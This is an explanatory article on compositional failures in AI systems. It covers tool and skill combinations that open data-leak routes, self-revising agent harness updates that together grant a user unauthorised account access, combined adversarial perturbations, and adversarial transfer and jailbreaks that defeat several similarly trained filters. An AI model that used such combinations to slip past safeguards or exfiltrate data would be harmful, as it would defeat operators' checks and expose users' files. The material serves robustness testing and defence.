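# Compositional failures of AI systems and the limits of validation testing

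## What is a compositional failure, and what does validation testing check?

A compositional failure occurs when inputs or components that each pass their tests alone fail in combination. Software engineers encountered this problem long before modern AI, in program modules that worked separately but failed when combined. It matters for AI because many deployed systems combine a model with filters, tools, stored memory and sometimes other models. Each of these is a component, meaning a part that is built or tested separately. Before release, developers carry out validation testing, which checks whether the system behaves acceptably on a chosen set of inputs and conditions.

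Suppose an agent, a language model that can act through tools, has two tools. One reads files on the user's computer but has no network access, and the other calls outside services over the network but cannot read files. The operator forbids sending files out and enforces this rule by rejecting any tool that can do both. Each tool passes, but the agent can read a private document with one and send it away with the other. The operator would catch this by applying the same rule to the whole installed set instead of to each tool separately. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case in its study of skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do.

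It would be easy to read too much into the example. "Safe" here means only that a tool matches nothing on a list: Wang and colleagues sort skills by eight capabilities and forbid ten combinations of them, and a skill that clears the list may still be malicious in some other way. They also assume that all installed skills run in one shared session, whereas a sandbox or a list of permitted network addresses could close the route. And a route for a leak is not yet a leak, since the model still has to make the calls. (Human reviewers upheld only about a fifth of the combinations that an automatic scan had flagged.)

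### What a passed test lets a developer infer

The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes verification, validation and testing, which are often confused in everyday usage. Verification checks a system against the specification its builders received. Validation checks it against the needs of an intended use, so it requires knowing who will use the system and for what. Testing is one of several methods for either purpose, and it uses a fixed, repeatable procedure to determine a measurable property. NIST still listed the document as a draft outline in July 2026, but the link between validation and intended use comes from the older quality standard ISO 9000.

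Much testing in machine learning uses held-out data, which are labelled examples that developers keep out of training. They run the finished model on these examples and count the right answers. If a model that reads road signs gets 9,700 of 10,000 images right, they infer that it will be right about 97% of the time in use. This inference is sound only if future inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, in the same proportions. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound partly because a system's surroundings change.

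Even if nothing changes, 97% is an average, and a model can reach it while always failing on a rare combination of conditions. Suppose one image in a hundred has fog and, independently, one in a hundred has a sticker on the sign. About one of the 10,000 images then has both, so a model that fails on every such image loses about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

Engineers of complicated systems test the components, then the connections between them, then the assembled whole. According to iTeh Standards' *Overview of testing AI systems*, international guidance on testing AI includes component, integration and system levels. Anyone who relies mainly on the component results assumes that safe parts make a safe whole. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls this the "compositionality assumption" and argues that it fails for agents, citing groups of models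 whose joint output varied greatly with the order in which they took part.

NIST is more measured, but its outline gives several reasons the inference is weaker for AI than for ordinary software. Engineers cannot easily predict how a model will affect what they build on it. Components often interact in networks, without clean layers that testers can reason about one at a time. Model developers also seldom know how resellers and customers will use their models, and customers lack the developers' technical insight.

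A test suite covers only the cases on its list, whereas a safety claim, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), covers all the states of the system and its environment that the analysts foresaw. Evidence can therefore refute a safety claim but never establish it outright.

### Altered inputs and attackers

Inputs can combine just as components can. A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer the same, such as a slight blur on a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that somebody deliberately alters or builds to make a model err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version for altered inputs. Starting from a natural input $x$, an altered input $x'$ qualifies if the model misclassifies it and

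$$D(x,x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two and $\epsilon$ is a small budget. The budget stands in for the requirement that the true answer has not changed. It is a poor stand-in for some tasks. In malware detection the attacker may rewrite as much of a program as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). The goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The capability may be a limit $\epsilon$ on how much the attacker can change the input. The knowledge may range from full access to the model's internals ("white-box") to seeing only its answers ("black-box"). Carlini and colleagues insist on stating a threat model because without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since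 an attacker with no limits could corrupt the model itself.

Given a threat model, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still answers correctly under the stated attack. In the ideal case the attack is a perfect search of the whole budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x')=y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x')\le\epsilon\big].$$

Here $f$ is the model and $y$ the correct answer. Robust accuracy usually can't be calculated exactly for larger models, so evaluators run the best attack they have and count the inputs the model still gets right. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 images right and an attack then makes it get 400 of those wrong, its robust accuracy under that attack is 55%, though a better attack might give a lower figure.

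The attack success rate instead measures the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. In the example it is 400 of 950, or 42%, if only images that the model had got right count as attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate also depends on the threat model, on the person or program that judges success, and on how the evaluator combines repeated tries. An attack that works on 5% of single tries works at least once in 50 independent tries with probability $1-0.95^{50}$, about 92%, and an evaluator could report either figure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, rules out direct comparison of success rates across different threat models or attack objectives.

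### Three ways of failing together

In a conjunction the harm needs A and B. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible version. Spera describes an agent by its capabilities, together with rules by which some capabilities yield others, and writes $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for everything the agent can reach from a starting set $A$. Let there be one rule, $\{u_1,u_2\}\to f$, with $f$ forbidden. Then

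$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

If every rule needed only one capability, two safe agents would always make a safe pair, because the pair could reach only what one of them could already reach alone. Safe parts therefore guarantee a safe whole in some systems, but not in those where a rule needs two or more capabilities together. Spera does not present the underlying mathematics as new, and a proof that such failures can exist does not show how often they occur. Suppose an agent has ten file-reading tools and ten network tools, and a policy forbids using the two kinds together. All 20 tests of single tools pass, but 100 of the 190 possible pairs break the policy.

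In accumulation, by contrast, small effects add up until they cross a threshold. Suppose a model gives the correct label a score of 0.63 and switches to a wrong label once that score falls below 0.50. Each of eight available alterations lowers the score by 0.03. One alteration lowers it to 0.60 and four lower it to 0.51, but any five lower it to 0.48 and cause an error. Capping the size of each alteration therefore gives little protection by itself. For example, the common per-pixel budget for image attacks, which Carlini and colleagues describe, limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change.

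In a common-cause failure, one input defeats several parts for the same reason, even if the parts don't interact. Suppose two filters each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful requests. If their misses were independent, about one request would get past both, because 1% of 1% of 10,000 is one. But if the filters were trained on similar data and 60 of the 100 misses are the same requests, 60 get through. Each filter performs exactly as it did in its own test, but the estimate for the pair is too low by a factor of 60. An attacker can deliberately look for requests that both filters miss. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which attackers construct on the target system, from transfer attacks, which they construct on a different one. An adversarial input transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one its maker used, so an attack constructed on one filter can defeat both.

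### Why changing one factor at a time misses a joint failure

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that revise their own harness, which is the memory, instructions and tools around the model. In the paper's introductory example, one update adds a person named Bob to a group that may access the bank accounts on file. Another update adds a bank account that Bob is not supposed to access to the file. Together, the two updates give him access to that account.

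| Bob in the authorised group | Account on file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe |
| Yes | No | Safe |
| No | Yes | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Bob can reach the account |

A tester who begins with neither update and tries one at a time sees the first three rows. A system with no fault whatever would give the same three results. Those rows therefore cannot separate the faulty system from the sound one, however often the tester repeats them. Write $g(a,b)=1$ for an unsafe result and 0 for a safe one. Each update on its own has an effect of zero, and the whole fault sits in the interaction,

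$$g(1,1)-g(1,0)-g(0,1)+g(0,0)=1,$$

which nobody can compute without the last row.

The argument depends on where the tester starts. If Bob had already belonged to the group, adding the account would have exposed the fault immediately. The argument also assumes pass-or-fail results and a pure conjunction. In the accumulation example, a tester who recorded the scores would see each alteration reduce the 0.13 margin by 0.03, and could predict a failure at five alterations if the effects add. In a conjunction, the individual changes may have no measurable effect on the scores.

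Zhang and colleagues ran all four rows on working agents. They included a pair of updates only if the first three rows were safe and each update left the agent useful. Before counting a failure, they inspected the agent's actions as well as the final verdict. They found 43 failures of pairs. They also found 18 failures of triples in which all seven smaller configurations (no update, each single update, each pair) were safe, so a tester who had checked every pair would still have missed them. The researchers assembled the combinations themselves and used a single language model, so this is good evidence that such failures arise but weak evidence of how often they occur in products. The number of rows grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors that each have two settings give 1,024 configurations, and a tester who changes one factor at a time from a fixed start tests only 11 of them.

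### Accidents and attacks

That experiment had no attacker. The agents' updates were ordinary attempts at improvement, and some of them clashed. For accidents like this, it makes sense to ask how often normal use brings the factors together. For the road-sign model, they came together in one image in 10,000. But someone who knows about the weakness can put up a sticker and wait for a foggy morning, so that rate doesn't measure the risk of a deliberate attack.

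Average performance and performance against an attacker call for different measurements. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) averages a model's performance over 75 combinations of type and strength of image damage, none of them tailored to the model. If a model reads an image correctly in 74 of the 75 damaged versions, its average accuracy on that image is almost 99%, but its accuracy against an attacker who can choose the version is zero. Random trials are also a slow way to find the rare faults an attacker would search for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion.

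Those authors infer that if a powerful attacker tries to break a system and fails, that is strong evidence against accidental failure too. This seems right for failures within the threat model, but accidents may fall outside it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training against small adversarial perturbations improved resistance to many kinds of image damage but significantly worsened performance on fog and altered contrast. The inference from ordinary errors to vulnerability under attack is stronger. The same paper argues that a model that still errs under random damage will not withstand the worst case.

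Much of the literature nevertheless treats the two separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, expressly leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The successor that NIST (2026) released for comment in November focuses on attacks on agentic systems. The clash between Bob's new access and the new account can happen without an attacker, so the 2025 catalogue would not cover it.

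## Why can changes to an input that are harmless one at a time cause an error together?

Altered images are a good place to study combined changes, because a researcher can measure both how large a change is and how far it moves the model's score. The simplest model to work with is a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the result:

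$$h(x)=w\cdot x+b.$$

Suppose a photograph of a stop sign scores 1.0, and any positive score means "stop sign". The 1.0 is the margin, the amount by which the score can fall before the answer changes. Faint noise $r_1$ lowers the score by 0.6 and a slight darkening $r_2$ lowers it by 0.7, so the classifier passes both tests. With both changes,

$$h(x+r_1+r_2)=h(x)+w\cdot r_1+w\cdot r_2=1.0-0.6-0.7=-0.3,$$

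and the classifier gets the sign wrong. Each change has exactly the effect it had alone, so this is a plain case of accumulation.

Noise in an image also combines many changes that are harmless one at a time. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every pixel changes by 0.02. Each change moves the score by only 0.0002. If all 10,000 move it in the same direction, the total is 2.0, which is twice the margin. If their directions are random, most of them cancel and the typical total is about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore move the score about a hundred times as far as random noise with the same change per pixel.

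### What non-linear models add

In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on whether another is present. Let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when two changes are present and 0 otherwise, and let the score be

$$1-3\max(0,\;a+b-1).$$

The score is 1.0 with neither change, 1.0 with either one alone, and −2.0 with both. As with other conjunctions, testing each change separately does not reveal the drop. Many networks contain large numbers of units like this one, which output zero until their input crosses a threshold.

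For a smooth model and small changes, calculus gives the general form:

$$h(x+r_1+r_2)-h(x+r_1)-h(x+r_2)+h(x)\approx r_1^{\top}H\,r_2.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the model's sensitivity to one input value changes as another value changes. The left side is the same four-term contrast that isolated the fault in the agent with two clashing updates. It is zero for every linear classifier but can have either sign in a non-linear model, so the combined harm of two changes can also be less than the sum of their separate harms.

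Some changes interact before the input reaches the model. If $R$ rotates an image $x$ and $n$ is noise, rotating the noisy image gives $Rx+Rn$, while adding the noise to the rotated image gives $Rx+n$. Rotating the noisy image moves noise fitted to particular pixels onto different ones, so the order of two changes can matter even for a linear classifier.

### Two kinds of change within one budget

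In the stop-sign example, the attacker used two full allowances, one for noise and one for darkening. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked what happens if the attacker has to divide a single allowance between two kinds of perturbation. They were studying the larger question of whether one model can resist several kinds.

For a set $S$ of permitted changes, let $\mathcal R(S)$ be the share of inputs on which at least one change in $S$ makes the model err. With two sets there are three error rates to compare:

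$$\mathcal R_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac12\big[\mathcal R(S_1)+\mathcal R(S_2)\big],\qquad \mathcal R_{\text{union}}=\mathcal R(S_1\cup S_2),\qquad \mathcal R_{\text{mix}}=\mathcal R(S_{\text{mix}}),$$

$$S_{\text{mix}}=\{\,r_1+r_2:\ r_1\in\beta S_1,\ r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2,\ 0\le\beta\le1\,\}.$$

In the union, an attacker picks whichever type works best on each input, while in the mixture an attacker might use 30% of the noise budget and 70% of the rotation budget on the same image. Suppose noise defeats 10 images in 100 and rotation defeats 10 others. The average error is 10% and the union error is 20%. The mixture error is at least 20%, because the mixture includes the pure attacks at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$. An evaluator who tests each type separately and averages the results therefore reports the lowest of the three error rates.

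Theorem 1 describes data on which no model can be trained to resist both types of change. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$ and 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.02, so one weak feature barely helps predict the label, but their sum is informative. One attacker may shift every feature by up to $2\eta$ (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), which is enough to make the weak features look like those of the opposite label. Another may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2 (an $\ell_1$ limit), which is enough to reverse the strong feature. According to the theorem, every classifier has an average error of at least one half against these two attackers, which is no better than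 always giving the same label.

An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1 could be a +1 example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack or a −1 example after the $\ell_1$ attack. The two cases have identical distributions, and any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. The accuracies against these two particular attacks therefore add to exactly 100%, so a classifier that withstands one of them 90% of the time can withstand the other at most 10% of the time. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive. They prove a slightly weaker result (Theorem 2) for $\ell_\infty$ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. In one setting, separate classifiers can each keep their error below 10% against one type, but any single classifier's error averages at least about 42.5% across both.

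On such data, a good result on one test is a reason to expect a bad result on the other. Real images are less extreme, and Tramèr and Boneh say that their data are much simpler than real data. The networks they trained to resist several types of change at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for one type.

#### When mixing helps the attacker

Claim 3 concerns linear classifiers and changes whose size a norm limits, such as the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes above. For these, the mixture error equals the union error. A mixture lowers the score by

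$$\beta\,(\text{damage of } r_1)+(1-\beta)\,(\text{damage of } r_2),$$

which is a weighted average and cannot exceed the larger of the two. In the stop-sign example, full noise costs 0.6 and full darkening costs 0.7, so every division of one budget costs between 0.6 and 0.7 and never reaches the margin of 1.0. The failure in that example came entirely from the doubled budget.

The argument holds only if damage grows in proportion to the budget, and for rotations and shifts it does not. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, a rotation or shift moves the strong feature to another position, where the classifier gives it less weight. The budget $N$ is the number of positions available. If the most damaging position is close by, the attacker can do all the damage with a small part of the budget and use the rest for noise.

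The proof of Theorem 4 constructs an input of this kind. In units of the damage that full noise can do, noise alone and the best shift alone each do 1.0. The margin is 1.1, so neither causes an error. With $N=49$, which corresponds to shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the most damaging position uses up only 2 of the 49, leaving 47/49 of the noise budget. The mixture therefore does about $1.00+0.96=1.96$, which exceeds the margin. The theorem is that a linear classifier on these data has a strictly higher error against mixtures than against the union, provided that all its feature weights are positive and the strong feature has the largest.

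The classifier in this proof is linear, so the two effects add without interacting. The attacker gains because the first part of the shift budget causes most of the damage. Holding the total budget fixed therefore rules out extra budget as the explanation of a joint failure, but does not prove that the changes interact.

Non-linear classifiers can be weaker against mixtures even when both changes are norm-bounded. On the same kind of data with somewhat different limits, Tramèr and Boneh construct a non-linear classifier that errs on at most 35% of inputs against the union, and prove that every classifier errs on at least 50% against mixtures. The mixture in the proof uses two thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget to erase the signal in the weak features and one third of the $\ell_1$ budget to set the strong feature to zero. Nothing in the altered input then indicates the label, so no observer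 could do better than chance, and it seems wrong to blame the model. Each change alone meets the definition of a perturbation, which requires that the correct answer stay the same, but the two together do not.

Tramèr and Boneh also tried mixtures on neural networks they had trained on whichever of two attacks was worse for each image. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 1,000 test images from each.

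| Data | Types of change | Robust accuracy, union | Robust accuracy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ noise, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise, $\ell_1$ noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The results match the theory. Mixing noise with rotation lowers accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, though the attacker has no more budget than before. Mixing two norm-bounded changes lowers it by only 3. Tramèr and Boneh say this last result agrees with Claim 3, because networks behave almost linearly close to an input. That is a fair approximation, but the mixtures still caused errors on about 30 images where the union attack had failed.

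### Six changes at full strength

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, dropped the shared budget and gave each change its own limit, which stays the same however many changes the attack includes. Rotation may reach 10 degrees either way, for example, and hue may move anywhere on the colour wheel. Their composite attack applies each change to the result of the previous one. Five of the changes are visible alterations (hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast) and the sixth is $\ell_\infty$ noise. One search adjusts the size of each change within its limit to maximise the model's error, and another adjusts the order.

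Hsiung and colleagues tested four versions of one network on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, but only against $\ell_\infty$ noise. They made the third by taking a model trained against this noise and training it further on composite attacks. The table gives the percentage of images that each of these three got right. It omits the fourth, which had a less compute-intensive form of noise training and did worse than the second under every attack listed.

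| Changes the attack may use | Ordinary training | Noise-trained | Composite-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 48.2 |
| Those two, rotation, brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Those four, contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| Those five, noise | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

The noise-trained model's accuracy falls from 38.1% under one change to 2.8% under six. However, the hue change is not harmless, since it lowers that model's accuracy by 24 points on its own. A full turn of the colour wheel may also remove information that some of the 1,000 categories depend on.

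The order of the changes made a clear difference. The noise-trained model's accuracy was 7.1% when the attack applied all six changes in random order and 2.8% when the search chose the order. In tests with only two changes, contrast followed by noise caused errors on 58.2% of the images that this model had originally got right, compared with 48.8% for noise followed by contrast. As in the rotation example, the likely reason is that noise added last fits the final image, while a later change distorts noise added earlier.

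Composite training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the five visible changes. Under those five, the composite-trained model gets 38.9% of images right and the noise-trained model 9.0%, though the composite-trained model is 2.4 points less accurate on unaltered images. It is also less accurate under $\ell_\infty$ noise alone, at 25.2% compared with 33.5% for the noise-trained model, the kind of trade-off that Tramèr and Boneh's theorems describe. Under all six changes together, it still gets 88% of images wrong, so Hsiung and colleagues' description of their method as robust to any combination of the tested changes is true only in comparison with the alternatives.

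### Added budget or interaction?

Each row of the table gives the attacker everything in the row above plus one or two more full allowances. The attacker can always leave a change out, so the extra allowances can never make the attack weaker, and accuracy would fall even if the changes had nothing to do with each other. The fall from 38.1% to 2.8% therefore doesn't prove that the changes reinforce one another.

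Hsiung and colleagues also report accuracy under each change alone, which allows a rough check on whether some images fail only under the combination. The noise-trained model's accuracy, 62.4% on unchanged images, falls by 24.3 points with hue, 11.4 with rotation, 8.8 with brightness, 6.5 with contrast and 4.0 with saturation, for a total of 55.0. If no image failed under more than one of these changes, 7.4% of images would survive all five separate tests. The model got 9.0% right under the five together. These averages therefore allow for the possibility that every image that failed under the combination had already failed under some single change.

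This reading is implausible because it would require almost no overlap between the images vulnerable to each change. Tramèr and Boneh found that, on most images, their models resisted either every type of change or none. The ordinarily trained model provides firmer evidence. The five single changes lowered its accuracy by a total of 47.9 points, so it must classify at least 28.2% of images correctly under each change alone, yet it classifies only 21.1% correctly under the combination. At least 7% of images therefore failed only in combination, provided that the single-change searches found the worst cases. Those failures could still result from small effects adding up, as in the stop sign example. The last row provides no evidence about combinations for this model, because noise alone reduces its accuracy to zero.

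A low score under combined changes thus has three possible explanations. The input may have been vulnerable to one of the changes anyway, several effects may have added up as the total budget grew, or the changes may have interacted so that their joint effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects. Average scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and both of these studies used image classifiers that are now several generations old. Work from 2026 follows individual inputs instead.

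#### Robots under six disturbances

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, they disturbed the camera position, the lighting, the image quality, the wording of the instruction, and the robot's starting pose and movement accuracy. They ran each of 400 starting situations under each disturbance alone, then under all six together at the same values. They call a case an emergent failure if the robot succeeds in all six single runs but fails in the joint run, and a compensated success if it fails at least one single run but succeeds in the joint run.

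Emergent failures were common. At the mildest of three severity levels, the model VLA-JEPA failed 13.0% of the joint runs, and three quarters of those failures were in situations where it had passed all the single-change tests. Compensated successes were also common, and they can hide emergent failures in an average. For the model OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5% of situations were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. Its joint success rate was therefore almost the same as the share of situations where it passed all the single-change tests, although the two results differed in more than a quarter of situations.

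A larger disturbance budget cannot explain compensated successes, because the robot does better under strictly more disturbance. Chance can explain some of them, because three of the six models choose their movements partly at random, and an unlucky run with a single disturbance may count as a vulnerability. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests of those models and found that the rates hardly changed, but pure luck would also produce steady rates. The compensated successes of OpenVLA-OFT are more persuasive because it does not choose its movements at random. The emergent failures remain ambiguous, because the joint run applies all six disturbances at full size and the tests record only success or failure, not how close a run came to failing.

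#### Images and text together

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested some vision-language models, which take an image and a text and return an answer, by altering the image, the text or both. It counted an error on the combined changes as a joint failure only if the model was right on the original and after each change alone. In one case, the model still answered "brown" when the shading of some donuts was slightly changed or the question about their colour was reworded, but it answered "yellow" when both changes were made.

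For models that reveal their scores, they then asked whether the single tests had already implied the failure. Let $\eta$ be the margin of the right answer over the wrong one that the model eventually gave, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the effects simply add, the joint margin should be

$$\tilde\eta=\eta_{\text{image only}}+\eta_{\text{text only}}-\eta_{\text{neither}}.$$

Suppose the original margin is 2.0, and the two changes reduce it to 0.8 and 0.9 when applied separately. If their effects add, applying both reduces the margin by 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3, to −0.3, which is an error even without any interaction between the changes. If the separate changes instead leave margins of 1.5 and 1.6, adding their effects gives a margin of 1.1, so an error when both are applied must come from an interaction.

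Of the 84,768 joint failures that Duan and colleagues could classify, 83.5% were additive and 16.5% were interactions. The share of interactions ranged from 13.8% to 22.6% across combinations of model and task, and was highest where the model had to judge statements about a pair of images. In the typical joint failure, the margin fell less than addition predicted, so the two effects partly offset each other. This is the most direct test so far of what combined changes do, and it favours accumulation over interaction as the usual cause. The split depends on the scale, since effects that add up in logarithms do not add up in probabilities. The test also covers only models that expose their scores. Duan and colleagues found joint failures in the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash too, but did not classify them this way.

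In 8.3% of the cases that first looked like failures when both changes were applied, the two changes together had altered the correct answer, although each alone had preserved it. Counting every changed output as an error would have wrongly classified these cases as model failures.

Harm can also accumulate when a single kind of change to text is repeated. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions for language models without changing the right answer, and found that adding more typos, or more of certain other changes, worsened performance further. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or altered spacing, lowered the scores of even newer models, by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning).

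Few of these studies hold the total amount of change fixed, as Tramèr and Boneh did. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It tested four models that locate objects in images and found that changing both image and text sometimes did at least as much damage as changing only one, with smaller edits to each. This suggests an efficient attack, but two edits at 60% of full strength still add up to more than one at 100%. It is also unclear how to measure the total across such different changes. The number of changes is not a reliable measure, because *TESTNAV* (2026), which searches for combinations of changes to test, reports that an input's faithfulness to the original does not fall steadily as changes accumulate.

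If most joint failures are additive, testers can learn more from tests of single changes by recording margins as well as passes. In Duan and colleagues' data, the sum of the single effects pointed to an error in about five of every six classified failures, so a rule based on that sum would miss the remaining sixth. Duan and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the rule would raise on combinations that the model handled correctly, but the offsetting effects suggest that it would raise some. Testers also cannot apply the rule to a model that returns only an answer.

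## Why does the same adversarial input fool different models, and do layered safeguards help?

An attacker who sees only a model's answers cannot measure margins either, but can prepare an adversarial input on another model and try it on the first. Such inputs often fool both. Developers usually surround a model with filters and monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Many of these safeguards are also models, so they may share mistakes too.

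### Features that models share

The classic explanation of transfer comes from work on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

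$$\text{useful: } \mathbb E[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb E\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big]>0.$$

A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs can help a model tell them apart, but it is not robust, because an attacker can reverse it without visibly changing the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model may learn to depend on such textures as well as on ears and tails. Two models trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses these features for one model also reverses them for the other.

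Ilyas and colleagues looked for useful but fragile features by building a training set whose labels appear to be wrong. They altered each photograph slightly until a classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" with nothing catlike in it except the perturbation. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still had good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify cats, and the second model must have been able to use patterns that came from the first. This is strong evidence that such features exist, but it does not prove that every adversarial example exploits them. Ilyas and colleagues cite a way to construct adversarial examples that do not.

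Models can also share features that are not fragile. Adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile features, yet *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer well to other models. The adversarially trained models in its benchmark relied more on whole objects and less on local texture. Most other models use object-level features too, so perturbations that disrupted those features worked on many models. Hardening each model separately may therefore make models fail in more similar ways.

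In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) suggest that the same adversarial input can fool different models because of how networks store information. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let some concepts overlap, so changing one disturbs others. In synthetic settings, this overlap was enough to make networks vulnerable, and networks trained on similar data developed similar overlaps.

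### Two networks that compute the same function

Shared features do not explain why some attacks fail to transfer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Text jailbreaks often work on several language models, but in 2024 teams led by Rylan Schaeffer and Javier Rando each reported that image jailbreaks did not transfer between vision-language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that transfer depends on whether the attack changes the input or the model's representation of it, which is the numbers the model computes from the input on the way to its answer.

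Their argument starts with a network $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a representation made up of $H$ numbers and $w$ holds the weights that turn it into a score. A second network stores the same information in different coordinates. For some invertible matrix $Q$, it has the representation $\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $\tilde w=Q^{\top}w$. The two changes cancel:

$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)=f(x).$$

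An attack that replaces $x$ with $x+\delta$ therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks, whatever $\delta$ is. Suppose the attacker instead adds $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the second's changes by

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

These are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{\top}w=w$, which means both networks use the same weights. For example, suppose each network stores two numbers, and the first network uses only the first number. The second network stores the same numbers in reverse order and uses only the second, so the two networks give the same answer to every input. But subtracting 1 from the first stored number in each network lowers the first network's score by 1 and doesn't change the second network's score.

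Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much harm carries over if $Q$ is a random rotation. The most damaging change of a given size points along $w$, and the harm to the second network as a fraction of the harm to the first is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For $H=4{,}096$, a common size in language models, this is 1.2%, and the chance that $R$ is as large as 10% in either direction is below three in a billion.

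Networks that compute the same function respond identically to every input, so the part of the argument about inputs is true by construction. Separately trained networks agree on most ordinary inputs but may not agree on adversarial ones. Something like shared features is still needed to explain why input attacks transfer in practice. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may also differ by more than a rotation.

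### Tests on trained models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers, each about 95% accurate, that had the same architecture and differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on new classifiers as on the source classifiers used to build them. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the source classifiers but much less often on new ones. The first layer was a partial exception, possibly because the classifiers' representations have diverged least there. Larger perturbations did more damage to the source classifiers but did not transfer better.

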